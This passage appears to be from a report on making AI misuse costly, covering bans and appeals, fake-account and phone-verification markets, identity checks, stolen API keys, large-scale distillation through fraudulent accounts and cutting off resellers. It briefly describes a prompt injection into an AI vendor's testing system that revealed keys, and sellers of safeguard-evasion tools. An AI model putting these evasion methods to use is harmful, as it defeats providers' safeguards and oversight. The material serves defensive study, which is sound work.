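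The warning makes sense because the organisation is often not the abuser. A company with a million users of its own needs time to find the one causing trouble, unless it already gives OpenAI an identifier for each of them. But the warning also gives an organisation set up for abuse about a week to move its work elsewhere.

The rules for OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models are stricter. OpenAI may suspend access for seven days when suspicious activity passes a threshold not given in the guide. It promises human review and warnings before cutting off an individual user, but if a customer hasn't supplied user identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. Customers can ask support to restore access sooner. Under the GPT-5 rules, OpenAI couldn't unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block on one user was effectively permanent.

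Anthropic's published measures include warnings, suspensions and bans. Anthropic also reserves the right to "block or modify model outputs" when a request breaks its rules, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an archived record of the policy. That wording would cover weakening an answer without telling the user, as well as refusing, though Anthropic does tell Fable 5 users when it switches them to an older model.

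Anthropic also publishes how many people it bans and how many appeal. The figures for the first half of 2025 come from Anthropic (2025), and those for the second half from Anthropic (2026):

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1,450,000 |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 2.9% | 3.3% |

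In the second half of the year, Anthropic overturned about one ban in 850. The rest were not necessarily correct, because more than 96% of banned users never appealed. If their bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, about 47,000 accounts would have lost access by mistake. The true number may well be lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but it could be higher if reviewers wrongly rejected some appeals. The totals also cover much more than dangerous requests. For example, Anthropic lists opening an account from an unsupported country among its reasons for a ban.

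An appeal doesn't have to reveal how the detector works. A banned user can describe their work, and a reviewer can compare that description with the account's history without disclosing which requests the detector flagged. But the user needs to know that they have been penalised and roughly why. A biologist who hears only that they broke the terms of service can't tell whether to send proof of their laboratory job or of the country they live in.

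## Making it costly for banned users to return

Even a correct ban achieves little if the banned user can open another account five minutes later. Someone who earns $2 a day earns back the price of a ten-cent account in 72 minutes, compared with two and a half days for the $5 account in the earlier example.

To raise the replacement cost, a company can ask new users for something hard to get in bulk, such as a phone number, a computer it hasn't already banned, a security chip or a legal identity. Criminals sell or fake all of these, but some cost far more than others.

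### Four-cent accounts

The most detailed study of the market in fake accounts, *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013), is more than a decade old. With Twitter's permission, the researchers bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, mostly in orders of 1,000. The median price was four cents per account, and sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day. Prices hardly changed, which the researchers took as a sign that Twitter was putting little pressure on the sellers.

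Twitter shared its records of the accounts, so the team could see how sellers had passed each check. Twitter limited sign-ups from any one internet address, but the larger sellers had more than 10,000 addresses available on a given day, probably from hijacked computers. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, stopped 92% of the sign-up attempts that faced one, but the sellers' programs kept trying. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost 56% more on average than those without, but the difference was less than two cents (4.7 cents compared with three).

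Phone verification raised prices more. Some of the same sellers offered ordinary Facebook accounts for about ten cents and phone-verified ones for 45 cents to $1.50. The paper reports an increase of up to 150 times, but that compares phone-verified accounts on other services with unverified ones on Twitter. Within Facebook, the increase was 4.5 to 15 times. The team had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so it could not check whether the Facebook offers were real, and some may have been scams.

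Sellers also stockpiled accounts. The typical account was 31 days old when the team bought it, and one seller's were nearly a year old. Buyers valued age because Twitter wanted stronger evidence before it suspended an older account. Twitter's detectors mostly looked for spamming, so they eventually caught only 8% of the accounts that the team left unused. A company that puts new accounts on probation therefore has to expect sellers to hold accounts until the probation ends.

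The team then looked for traces of the sellers' sign-up programs. Many accounts had names built on the same template, and some programs filled in the form within a second or skipped steps that people usually take. Twitter used these signs to suspend several million accounts, an estimated 95% of those the 27 sellers had registered. Of 14,067 accounts that the team ordered immediately afterwards, 90% were already suspended when they were delivered.

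List prices barely changed, but if only one four-cent account in ten works, a working account costs 40 cents. Two weeks later, 54% of new purchases were dead, which brings the cost back down to about nine cents. Both cost estimates are a little high because some sellers promised to replace dead accounts. The purge wiped out the sellers' stock but didn't make it much harder to replace.

### Phone numbers

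Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues followed this up in 2014 with a study of Google accounts, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*. They bought 4,695 phone-verified accounts and examined another 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Sellers charged $85 to $500 per thousand accounts. SIM cards cost $140 to $420 per thousand, so some sellers must have been getting phone numbers for less.

One method started with a free texting service that gave a new number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. An account seller used that number to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, Google's phone service, and verified five Google accounts with each. One solved CAPTCHA was therefore enough to verify 25 accounts. People paid to solve CAPTCHAs charged 70 cents per thousand, so the phone check added about three thousandths of a cent to the cost of an account. For several months this method accounted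 for 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled, and the market price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30% to 40%.

In January 2014 Google blocked the numbers that came from CAPTCHAs. It also allowed only one account per number for other known internet phone numbers and for numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers. Prices returned to their old level. When the team bought 2,478 more accounts in April, only 12% used the internet carrier behind most of the earlier ones, down from 80%. However, some sellers had found internet phone services that were new to Google.

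The team recommends watching these prices, since a fall can be an early sign that a defence is failing. An AI company could do the same by regularly buying accounts for its own service from sellers. It would also learn how the sellers get past its checks and how many of their accounts it has already caught.

Researchers now publish such prices daily. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index, launched in December 2025, of what sellers charge to pass a text-message check on more than 500 platforms. The team identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and kept the top ten, using four at a time to calculate the index. In the year to July 2025, the average price was:

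| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. The comparison can't separate the two effects, but if the researchers are right, national rules on SIM cards can do more to make it expensive for banned users to return than most platforms can on their own.

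A platform benefits from those rules only if it can require a local number. If it accepts numbers from anywhere, an attacker can buy the cheapest. This probably helps explain why verifying a fake Facebook account costs about eight cents, while verifying a WhatsApp account costs $1.02 on average. WhatsApp users can see the country of a stranger's number, so someone who wants to pass as a local has to buy a local one. In the month before national elections, WhatsApp prices rose by an average of 15% in the countries voting, but the team found no such link for Facebook.

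The phone numbers sold for verification also vary in quality. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At equal list prices, a customer of the worse provider would pay over four times as much per working account. Much of the gap came from virtual numbers, which carry data identifying them as coming from a business service. Platforms now reject many of these, but they struggle to tell a seller's physical SIM card from anyone else's.

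### Banned computers and faked chips

A game company can also ban a cheater's computer, but Koskinas doubts that this is ever permanent. He writes that even perfect hardware fingerprinting would keep a determined *Valorant* cheater out for only "a little while", and some cheaters spend thousands of dollars on accounts and equipment to keep playing.

Device bans also work badly on shared computers. Banning the computer one cheater used in an internet cafe could block dozens of honest customers, so Riot exempted cafes. Many cafes in Turkey had cheats already installed, sometimes by the owner, and the exemption let people who used them escape device bans. Riot has started to withdraw the exemption from cafes where this keeps happening.

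Fingerprints made of serial numbers are also easy to forge, because software on the cheater's computer can report false numbers. Electronic Arts (EA) therefore made *Battlefield 6* depend on security features built into the machine. According to EA's *Secure Boot Information* (2025), the game won't run without Secure Boot, which checks the software that loads as the computer starts. The game also uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds cryptographic keys and can help verify the machine's identity. EA lists faked hardware identifiers among the problems these features address.

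Some honest players had motherboards whose manufacturers hadn't implemented the TPM properly. EA let these players in while it worked with the manufacturers on fixes. It knew cheats could exploit this exception by imitating a compliant chip, and it monitored them.

On May 12, 2026, EA launched a ranked mode together with several new detectors it had been holding back. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026), a post from July, reports that about a week later most cheat developers switched to faking TPM compliance. This got them past some of the new detectors, and EA's estimate of the share of matches with a cheater began to rise again. EA announced that it would close the allowance, which covered about 1.24% of active accounts. It had confirmed that most of those accounts were using the allowance to get around the anti-cheat checks, but some belonged to honest players who still had to install the manufacturer's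 fix. EA promised those players instructions and warnings inside the game.

EA began full enforcement on August 28, more than three months after the cheat developers switched. It again reported that 1.24% of players were non-compliant. Either the warnings had persuaded few people to update or EA was repeating the July figure.

EA never disclosed how many of the 1.24% were honest. If a fifth were, a game with a million players would have shut out about 2,500 honest players. Most could return by updating their motherboard's software, so the penalty was much milder than a mistaken ban. The original allowance was also defensible, because without it EA would have turned away customers at launch for having an incompatible motherboard. But cheaters could claim the allowance without showing that they had an incompatible motherboard.

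The game officially requires two further Windows security features but doesn't yet enforce them. EA plans to enforce these more selectively, perhaps only in ranked play or tournaments, or only for players whose activity looks suspicious.

### Bans that follow the person

South Korea requires a national identity number for gaming, so Riot can tie *Valorant* bans there to the person, and a cheater has to buy a new identity to return. Koskinas calls this "remarkably effective" at keeping cheaters out for longer, although he gives no figures. It might work less well in a country where identities are cheap.

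China also has identity rules, but some Chinese cheaters avoid them by using VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to play on servers elsewhere in Asia. Others can avoid the rules without using foreign servers, by buying accounts sold as already verified. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language shop that advertises TikTok accounts as "real-name" verified, which suggests they have passed China's national identity check.

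A criminal can also get somebody else to pass the check. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who sent victims to a copy of a service's verification page. The copy relayed everything to the real page, so the victim completed a genuine identity check while the criminal captured the verified session and the victim's documents. The criminal also ran bots that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, passed automated identity checks and stored the accounts for later.

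An identity check limits bulk abuse better than a phone check does, because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, while matching a photo ID to a live face normally requires a different person for each account. It does less against somebody who needs only one account, since they can use their own name if they don't expect to be caught, or pay a friend to pass the check.

### Identity checks and verified access to AI

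According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may require the check when somebody tries to use certain capabilities, during routine checks on accounts, or when an account shows signs of reselling Claude or operating from a country Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

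In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of the company's trusted-access programme for computer security to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. Members get fewer refusals. Those who provide more proof that they are defenders can apply for higher tiers, and the highest give access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to analyse software without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

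Verified access gives users something to lose that a sign-up fee can't. Somebody who loses an ordinary account loses very little, but a security researcher who loses verified status may lose a tool they need for work. An attacker has to fake or steal that status before getting any benefit from it. This works only if the classifiers and refusals described earlier prevent people from doing the dangerous things with an ordinary account.

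The provider also needs to see how people use their access. OpenAI warns that its more permissive models may come with limits for customers whose data it doesn't retain and for those who use them through another company's platform. In both cases, OpenAI may know who signed the contract but not who is using the model.

In biology, knowing a user's name helps even less. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. A scientist at such an institution could pass an identity check without lying, so Anthropic wants evidence about the institution as well as the account. Someone still has to decide which institutions to trust, and a mistake would affect everyone who works at the misjudged institution.

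### Stolen keys

An attacker with a stolen API key doesn't need to open an account. Anthropic points out that the thief can sell the key, use computing power that somebody else pays for, and hide their identity, because the requests appear to come from the key's owner.

Companies often leave keys in their own software. One French-speaking criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, take them apart and search them for keys and passwords. Criminals linked to the same group used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

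Other thieves pose as discount sellers. A group that spoke Russian and Ukrainian offered cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their real Anthropic logins. It then sold the logins to other resellers. In a similar scheme, the malware stayed on the victim's computer and collected the new key whenever somebody reset a stolen one. Replacing a key therefore cost the thief almost nothing, even less than replacing one of the four-cent Twitter accounts.

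Banning the account in such a case mainly punishes the victim. Cancelling the key is better, but it helps only briefly if the malware is still running. A key that works only from the customer's own servers would be less useful to a thief, unless the thief has broken into those servers.

Verified access will probably attract more of this. The criminal who relayed identity checks also planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system that made it reveal the vendor's keys. The criminal then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen different attempts to reach the model failed. A programme that vets its members carefully can still fail if one of them stores a key insecurely.

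### Thousands of accounts to copy one model

The largest networks of false accounts that AI companies have described belong to other AI developers. Distillation is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it secretly, on a large scale and without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Much of the access came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

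By September the numbers were much larger. The figures below come from Anthropic, and the account numbers may cover only part of each campaign:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Not given |
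| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Replacing 5,000 accounts would cost $25,000 at $5 each, or $250,000 at $50 each, and either sum is small for a company of Alibaba's size. If each account required a different person to show a photo ID and pass a live face check, Alibaba could probably still afford it, but recruiting 5,000 people without anyone noticing would be much harder.

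Anthropic now tries to trace the accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them together, instead of banning them one by one. Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic helped it link some of DeepSeek's accounts. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes each answer less useful for training. This lowers the value per day in the profit formula, and it works even when the attacker can replace accounts almost for free.

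The fraudsters also took advantage of special treatment, much as cheaters did in *Battlefield 6*. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because people setting up false accounts exploited these routes most often.

These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and outsiders can't easily check them. The three companies named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Fortune (2026) reported a debate over where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins, but that debate has little bearing on the account networks, because using thousands of false accounts breaks the terms of service whatever the purpose.

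### Privacy, exclusion and anonymity

Identity checks create a collection of documents and faces that somebody could steal or misuse, and people can't change a stolen face as they would a password. Anthropic leaves the images with Persona, the company that runs its checks, and looks at them there only when necessary, such as to review an appeal. It promises not to train models on them or share them for marketing. But Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy lists facial geometry templates among the data it may collect, and some laws treat these as biometric data. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* adds that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about concentrating identity data with a few vendors. Leaving the images with Persona protects them from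 a breach at Anthropic, but not from one at Persona.

The checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, temporary paper documents or student cards, so somebody whose only passport has expired may be stuck until a new one arrives. They can try again or contact support, but they would still need a valid document. Cheaper barriers, such as phone verification, exclude innocent people too. Google's data showed that 91% to 99% of accounts verified through the Indian and Indonesian carriers that criminals abused most were legitimate. Blocking those carriers would have excluded far more honest people than criminals, so limiting some of their numbers to one account each was a sensible compromise, though it can still inconvenience a family that shares a phone.

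Loss of anonymity is the hardest loss to compensate for. Moreno, Matic and colleagues (2023) studied free services that receive text messages on disposable numbers, and found that they have both honest and criminal uses. Some people use them to keep their real number private when they open an account. A company that blocks these numbers blocks honest users along with criminals. A dissident may have good reason not to give a foreign company a passport, especially since a court or government could legally demand the record.

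OpenAI keeps general models widely available, with safeguards, and asks for stronger proof of identity only for riskier capabilities. Most users avoid the extra checks, and a false name is less of a problem when the account can do little harm. But this approach doesn't help people who need both anonymity and the riskier capabilities. For example, a security researcher investigating their own government's spyware has to choose between identifying themselves and using a model that refuses much of what they ask.

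## Cutting off the businesses that sell abuse

Many banned users buy their next account from a seller. The seller depends on other businesses for a website, stock and a way to take payment. A defender who cuts off one of these can stop sales to thousands of customers without finding any of them.

The best target is the step that is hardest to replace, which isn't always the step that most sellers share. If every seller in a market buys its web address from the same company, that company can quickly expel them all, but they will be back within hours if a rival sells new addresses for a dollar. The defender needs to know how many alternatives exist, how much switching costs, and how much income the seller loses while switching.

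### Following spam to the bank

Several of the researchers who infiltrated the Storm botnet went on to map the whole business behind spam. One of them, Stefan Savage, explains in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011) that he had been reading a history of the drug war. According to that history, attempts to cut supply had failed because of a poor understanding of how the trade made money, and he thought computer security had the same problem.

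*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced spam from the link in the message to the bank that took the customer's money. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam, partly from anti-spam companies and partly by running captive copies of botnet software. Their programs visited the web domains behind 98% of the links and grouped sites with similar pages. The researchers kept only the sites that sold medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software. About 38% of all the links led to just 45 sales organisations. Most of these were affiliate programmes, which run the shop, take the payment and ship the goods, and pay independent spammers a commission of 30% to 50% for bringing in customers.

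One email advertising Viagra shows how widely the business was spread. A botnet called Grum sent the email, which linked to a Russian domain name. A machine in China directed visitors to the site, and the shop ran on a machine in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the shop's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the order arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

To identify the banks, the team tried to place 120 orders, avoiding prescription drugs and any software the university didn't already have a licence for. Each order used a different prepaid Visa card, and the company that issued the cards supplied records naming the merchant's bank. Banks authorised 76 of the orders, and 49 were delivered.

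Three steps had a dominant provider or something close to one, but they differed greatly in how easily a seller could find another:

| Step | Largest provider | Share of spam | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | NauNet, Russia | Almost 40% | Under $1 in bulk, from about 900 registrars |
| Web hosting | Evolva, Romania | Just over 10% | From $30 a month, or 20 cents or less per hijacked computer |
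| Payment | Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan | Over 60% | At least five days, plus money held back by the provider |

In one study, just three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. The researchers found no similar bottleneck among the suppliers of those goods.

Few banks want such customers because a bank has to cover the chargebacks if a merchant disappears. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that banks that do accept high-risk merchants commonly protect themselves by holding back 10% of a merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and that the merchant may forfeit all the money held after a complaint. A pharmacy with sales of $7,000 a day, the rough estimate for Storm's campaign, would lose about $300 in sales if it lost its domain name and needed an hour to set up another. If it lost its bank and needed ten days to find another, it would lose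 $70,000 in sales and up to $126,000 in held-back revenue.

The 95% figure depends on a small number of purchases and on the assumption that all of a programme's sites used the same bank. Repeat orders supported that assumption, with two exceptions. When Levchenko and colleagues ordered again over the next four months, they found that many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank was outside the original group.

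The team suggested that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to these banks. A few test purchases would keep the list of banks up to date, and the issuers could add a new bank faster than the sellers could find one.

### Closing the merchant accounts

Brand owners soon tried a more targeted version. From November 2011, they made test purchases from shops that were counterfeiting their products and reported the purchases to the card networks. The networks identified each merchant's bank and told it to deal with the account or risk a fine.

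McCoy and colleagues were already placing orders with 40 programmes, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software, and they obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. An account that drew a complaint nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The team then looked at what happened to a programme after one of its accounts went out of use:

| Next result | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
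|---|---|---|
| Payment through another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 21% |

Complaints evidently forced many sellers to change banks, which was expensive. The evidence in the last row that complaints put sellers out of business is much weaker. Among software sellers, the share with no further successful order was 38% after a complaint and 18% otherwise, but the 38% figure comes from only 16 accounts.

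The sellers' own messages are more persuasive. One software manufacturer had targeted every programme selling its products and each new account they opened. A programme called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that the programme was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, somebody on the forum reported that all the software programmes had closed.

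Only a brand's owner could complain about its sale, so two programmes kept their banks by dropping the products of the manufacturer that was complaining. The campaign also benefited when a Latvian bank that several programmes used collapsed at about the same time for unrelated reasons.

The pharmacies held out better. Their market was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against them were less thorough. They also began to screen for test purchases. Over two years, 14 programmes phoned the researchers to confirm an order, and some demanded a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. These checks also drove away genuine customers, a common problem for defenders. After one programme started asking for photo ID, a spammer who worked for it complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

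Other sellers disguised their payments. The share of pharmacy transactions carrying a false business category rose from about 10% in 2010 to almost 70% by mid-2012, and one software seller charged its customers through a Spanish car-rental agency. Banks close such accounts as soon as they notice the disguise, without waiting for a brand owner to complain. A few programmes tried PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without much success.

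The manufacturer's persistence seems to have mattered as much as its choice of target. A bank has little reason to accept a software pirate as a customer if it expects a complaint within weeks, whereas occasional complaints only make business more expensive.

### What happened when the servers went down

The most famous action against spam targeted a different step, hosting. McColo, a Californian company, hosted the control servers of six major botnets. On 11 November 2008, after a *Washington Post* investigation, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. The hijacked computers could no longer receive instructions, and spam dropped immediately. Google's *2008* (2009) puts the fall at 70%, and the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus saw a fall of about 60%.

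Other reports of the drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from mail providers that counted spam only after their blocklists had removed the botnets' messages. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) found something similar at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider's filter for mail sent to nonexistent addresses had stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days, but only about 50,000 after the shutdown. Much of the vanished spam had been easy to catch, so people behind good filters may have noticed little change.

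Spam was back to its old volume by the second half of March 2009, about four months later, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets and running them below capacity to avoid exposing another host. Later shutdowns achieved even less. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in under a month after a host called 3FN was shut down, and in two days after the shutdown of another called Real Host. Disabling individual botnets didn't help much either, because spammers could rent others.

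Four months of much less spam was still a good result for disconnecting one company. But McColo was a bottleneck only because the botnets' operators had carelessly put so much of their infrastructure in one place. They could correct that mistake, whereas pharmacies couldn't create more banks willing to serve them.

### Police against attack sellers

Both approaches have also been tried on "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Unlimited attacks cost about $20 a month, and many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

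Payment was the first target. Karami, Park and McCoy's *Stress Testing the Booters* examined how these sites took money, and the research led to action against the PayPal accounts of nearly two dozen leading booters. Krebs on Security (2015) reports that the share of these sites still active fell from 70–80% to about 50% within two days, and eventually to about 10%. More than half a dozen switched to Bitcoin and lost many of their customers.

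Cryptocurrency later became the usual way to pay, so that bottleneck has largely gone. In December 2022, police in several countries instead seized the domain names of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a study carried out with the police, measured the results. Twenty-five of the sites came back under new names, typically within a day, but they drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than before, presumably because many customers didn't find the new address or no longer trusted it.

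Attacks fell by 20% to 40% worldwide but recovered within about six weeks. Those figures may overstate the effect, since attacks often dip around Christmas. In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, with a median delay of 42 hours, and the number of attacks hardly changed. The first round had probably removed the less committed operators.

The British police also tried to reduce demand. They set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and years earlier had bought search adverts telling people that such attacks are illegal. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds and ran for six months. During that time, attacks on British targets stayed flat while attacks elsewhere kept growing, but the effect faded soon after the adverts stopped. Adverts like these suit teenagers who don't realise they are committing a crime, but would do little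 to discourage an extortion gang. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that it would be a success if only committed criminals were left in the market.

### Suing cheat sellers

Game companies have mostly sued the sellers themselves, with mixed results. LeagueSharp, which sold scripts for *League of Legends*, shut down in 2017 under a $10 million settlement with Riot. Bungie, the developer of *Destiny 2*, won about $12 million from the operator of Veteran Cheats, most of it from a claim of $2,000 for each cheat sold. In 2024 Activision, which publishes *Call of Duty*, won about $14.5 million from the Germany-based seller EngineOwning and some of the people behind it.

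The last two were default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to the lawsuit. A seller who ignores an American court and keeps no money in the United States may never pay, and many cheat sellers have stayed in business after being sued. Lawsuits probably work best on people who live or bank within the court's reach. They can also produce evidence for later investigations, such as the payment records that revealed Veteran Cheats' sales.

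Makers of cheating hardware may be easier to influence, because they need factories, stock and delivery services and can't move a warehouse quickly. In 2026 Electronic Arts reached an agreement with one such company. Such an agreement could reduce the supply of new devices, but it wouldn't disable the ones players already have.

Cheat shops that accept card payments have the same weakness as the pirated-software shops. A game company could buy a cheat, identify the seller's bank and complain to the card network, then repeat this whenever the seller opened another account. That should cost much less than a lawsuit, though the network would have to agree that selling cheats breaks its rules.

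### Scarce steps in the trade in AI access

A reseller of illicit access to an AI model needs working accounts or stolen keys, software to relay customers' requests, a place to advertise and a way to take payment. Stolen keys are plentiful, and a website or chat channel is easy to replace, but resellers may be scarcer. One that Anthropic described ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so shutting it down would have achieved far more than banning accounts one at a time.

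An AI company could measure this concentration by making its own test purchases. It could buy access from each reseller, send a request containing a unique phrase, and search its records for that phrase. This would reveal which account the reseller was using, and the payment might reveal the reseller's bank. If ten seemingly separate resellers used the same pool of accounts, the company would have found a bottleneck. If the phrase never appeared in the records, the reseller might be passing off a cheaper model as the company's.

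Blocking payments is less promising if resellers take cryptocurrency or use local payment services in countries where the AI company doesn't operate. Those services may have no reason to help, especially if reselling is legal there. Levchenko and colleagues expected the same difficulty with foreign banks, so they wanted to act through American card issuers, which is possible only if the customers pay with American cards.

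In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people from a group it calls Storm-2139 (unrelated to the Storm botnet). It accused them of using stolen API keys to access its AI services and selling that access along with tools for evading the safeguards. Customers used the service to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

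After the seizure, members of the group began guessing who else Microsoft would name, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. A seller can replace a website in a day but may take much longer to find partners it can trust. The police's fake booters similarly exploited customers' need to trust sellers. But without figures for misuse before and after the case, it is hard to tell whether Microsoft did more than interrupt one group.

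A reseller banned by one AI company can also move its customers to another company's models. The operator of the covert research platform described earlier moved its sensitive requests to another company's models when Anthropic's classifier blocked one. AI companies therefore have good reason to share what they learn. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

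By sharing information, AI companies could pursue a reseller everywhere at once, as the software manufacturer pursued the pirates' accounts from bank to bank. The most useful details would be those that are expensive to change, such as payment accounts and the sign-up software a reseller relies on. Companies would have to be careful about passing on customers' names or conversations, because one company's mistaken ban could then shut an innocent person out of every major model. Sharing also would not stop a reseller from running open-weight models on rented machines.

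### Controls after the model has answered

Some misuse requires something hard to get even after a model has helped, and controlling access to it works whichever model the attacker used. For example, someone who wants to build a virus from a published genetic sequence needs the DNA. Many companies that make DNA to order check the customer's identity and compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms. These checks can stop someone who got perfect instructions from an open-weight model.

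The checks are only as good as those of the least careful supplier. A buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen, split an order among several companies, or use a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. Somebody who can get a natural sample of a pathogen may not need to order DNA at all. AI companies can't close these gaps themselves, but they can warn suppliers about what attackers are asking for, and they have reason to support screening rules that apply to every supplier.

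In fraud, the bottleneck is often getting the money out. Herley's argument about money mules applies here too, because a scammer who uses a model to write a thousand convincing messages still has to find people willing to receive the stolen transfers. Banks can make mules even scarcer by delaying unusual payments to new recipients. This protection is weaker when victims pay in cryptocurrency, because nobody can simply reverse those payments, but the thief usually still needs an exchange to turn the cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

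Many abusers have no business to disrupt. The activist who attacked European political parties worked alone and wanted to damage his targets, not to sell anything. Taking keys away from people like him can slow them down if they rely on a steady supply. But somebody who pays for an ordinary subscription with their own card and asks for help stalking a former partner has no reseller to shut down, no customers to scare off, and no need to order anything or cash anything out. The AI company has to recognise the request or the pattern of use, because others may not get a chance to intervene later.

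## Keeping detectors current as attackers adapt

A detector usually catches less abuse as attackers find ways round it, so it needs continual updates. Riot released no changes to *Valorant* over the holidays at the end of 2024. Koskinas reports that cheat developers took advantage of the break, and that the number of cheaters whom Riot didn't catch right away began to grow. The share of ranked games with a cheater briefly reached 10% in Brazil. Once updates resumed, the share fell back below 1% worldwide, and over one January weekend Riot banned almost seven accounts a minute, its highest sustained rate.

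Many of the Brazilian cheaters used pixelbots, simple programs that find an enemy's outline on the screen and move the mouse towards it. Riot normally detects these quickly, but even these could spread during the freeze.

The timing fits, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the rise the freeze caused. Many players were also on holiday, and some had more time to cheat, so cheating might have fallen in January anyway. Brazil stood out even though every region had the same freeze, which suggests that local habits also mattered. Riot counts only the cheaters it identifies, so the true peak may have been higher. To isolate the freeze's effect, Riot would have to keep updating the game in some regions and not others, or compare holidays with and without updates. It may get the second comparison, because it planned to prepare surprise updates for future breaks.

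### Why detectors decay

Concept drift is a change over time in what abuse looks like, which makes a trained detector less accurate. Some drift is unrelated to the defence. In April 2003, spammers heavily advertised playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men. Fawcett notes that the campaign soon faded, and few of the words specific to it remained useful for recognising spam. Other spam topics return every year, such as Christmas offers, and some never go away, such as pornography and cheap mortgages.

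Spammers also change their wording because a filter has started to catch it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, point out that ordinary methods for handling drift allow for changes in the data over time, but not for changes made in response to the detector.

The team treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was a common type called naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word:

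score = log(share of mail that is spam / share that is legitimate) + sum over words of log(frequency in spam / frequency in legitimate mail)

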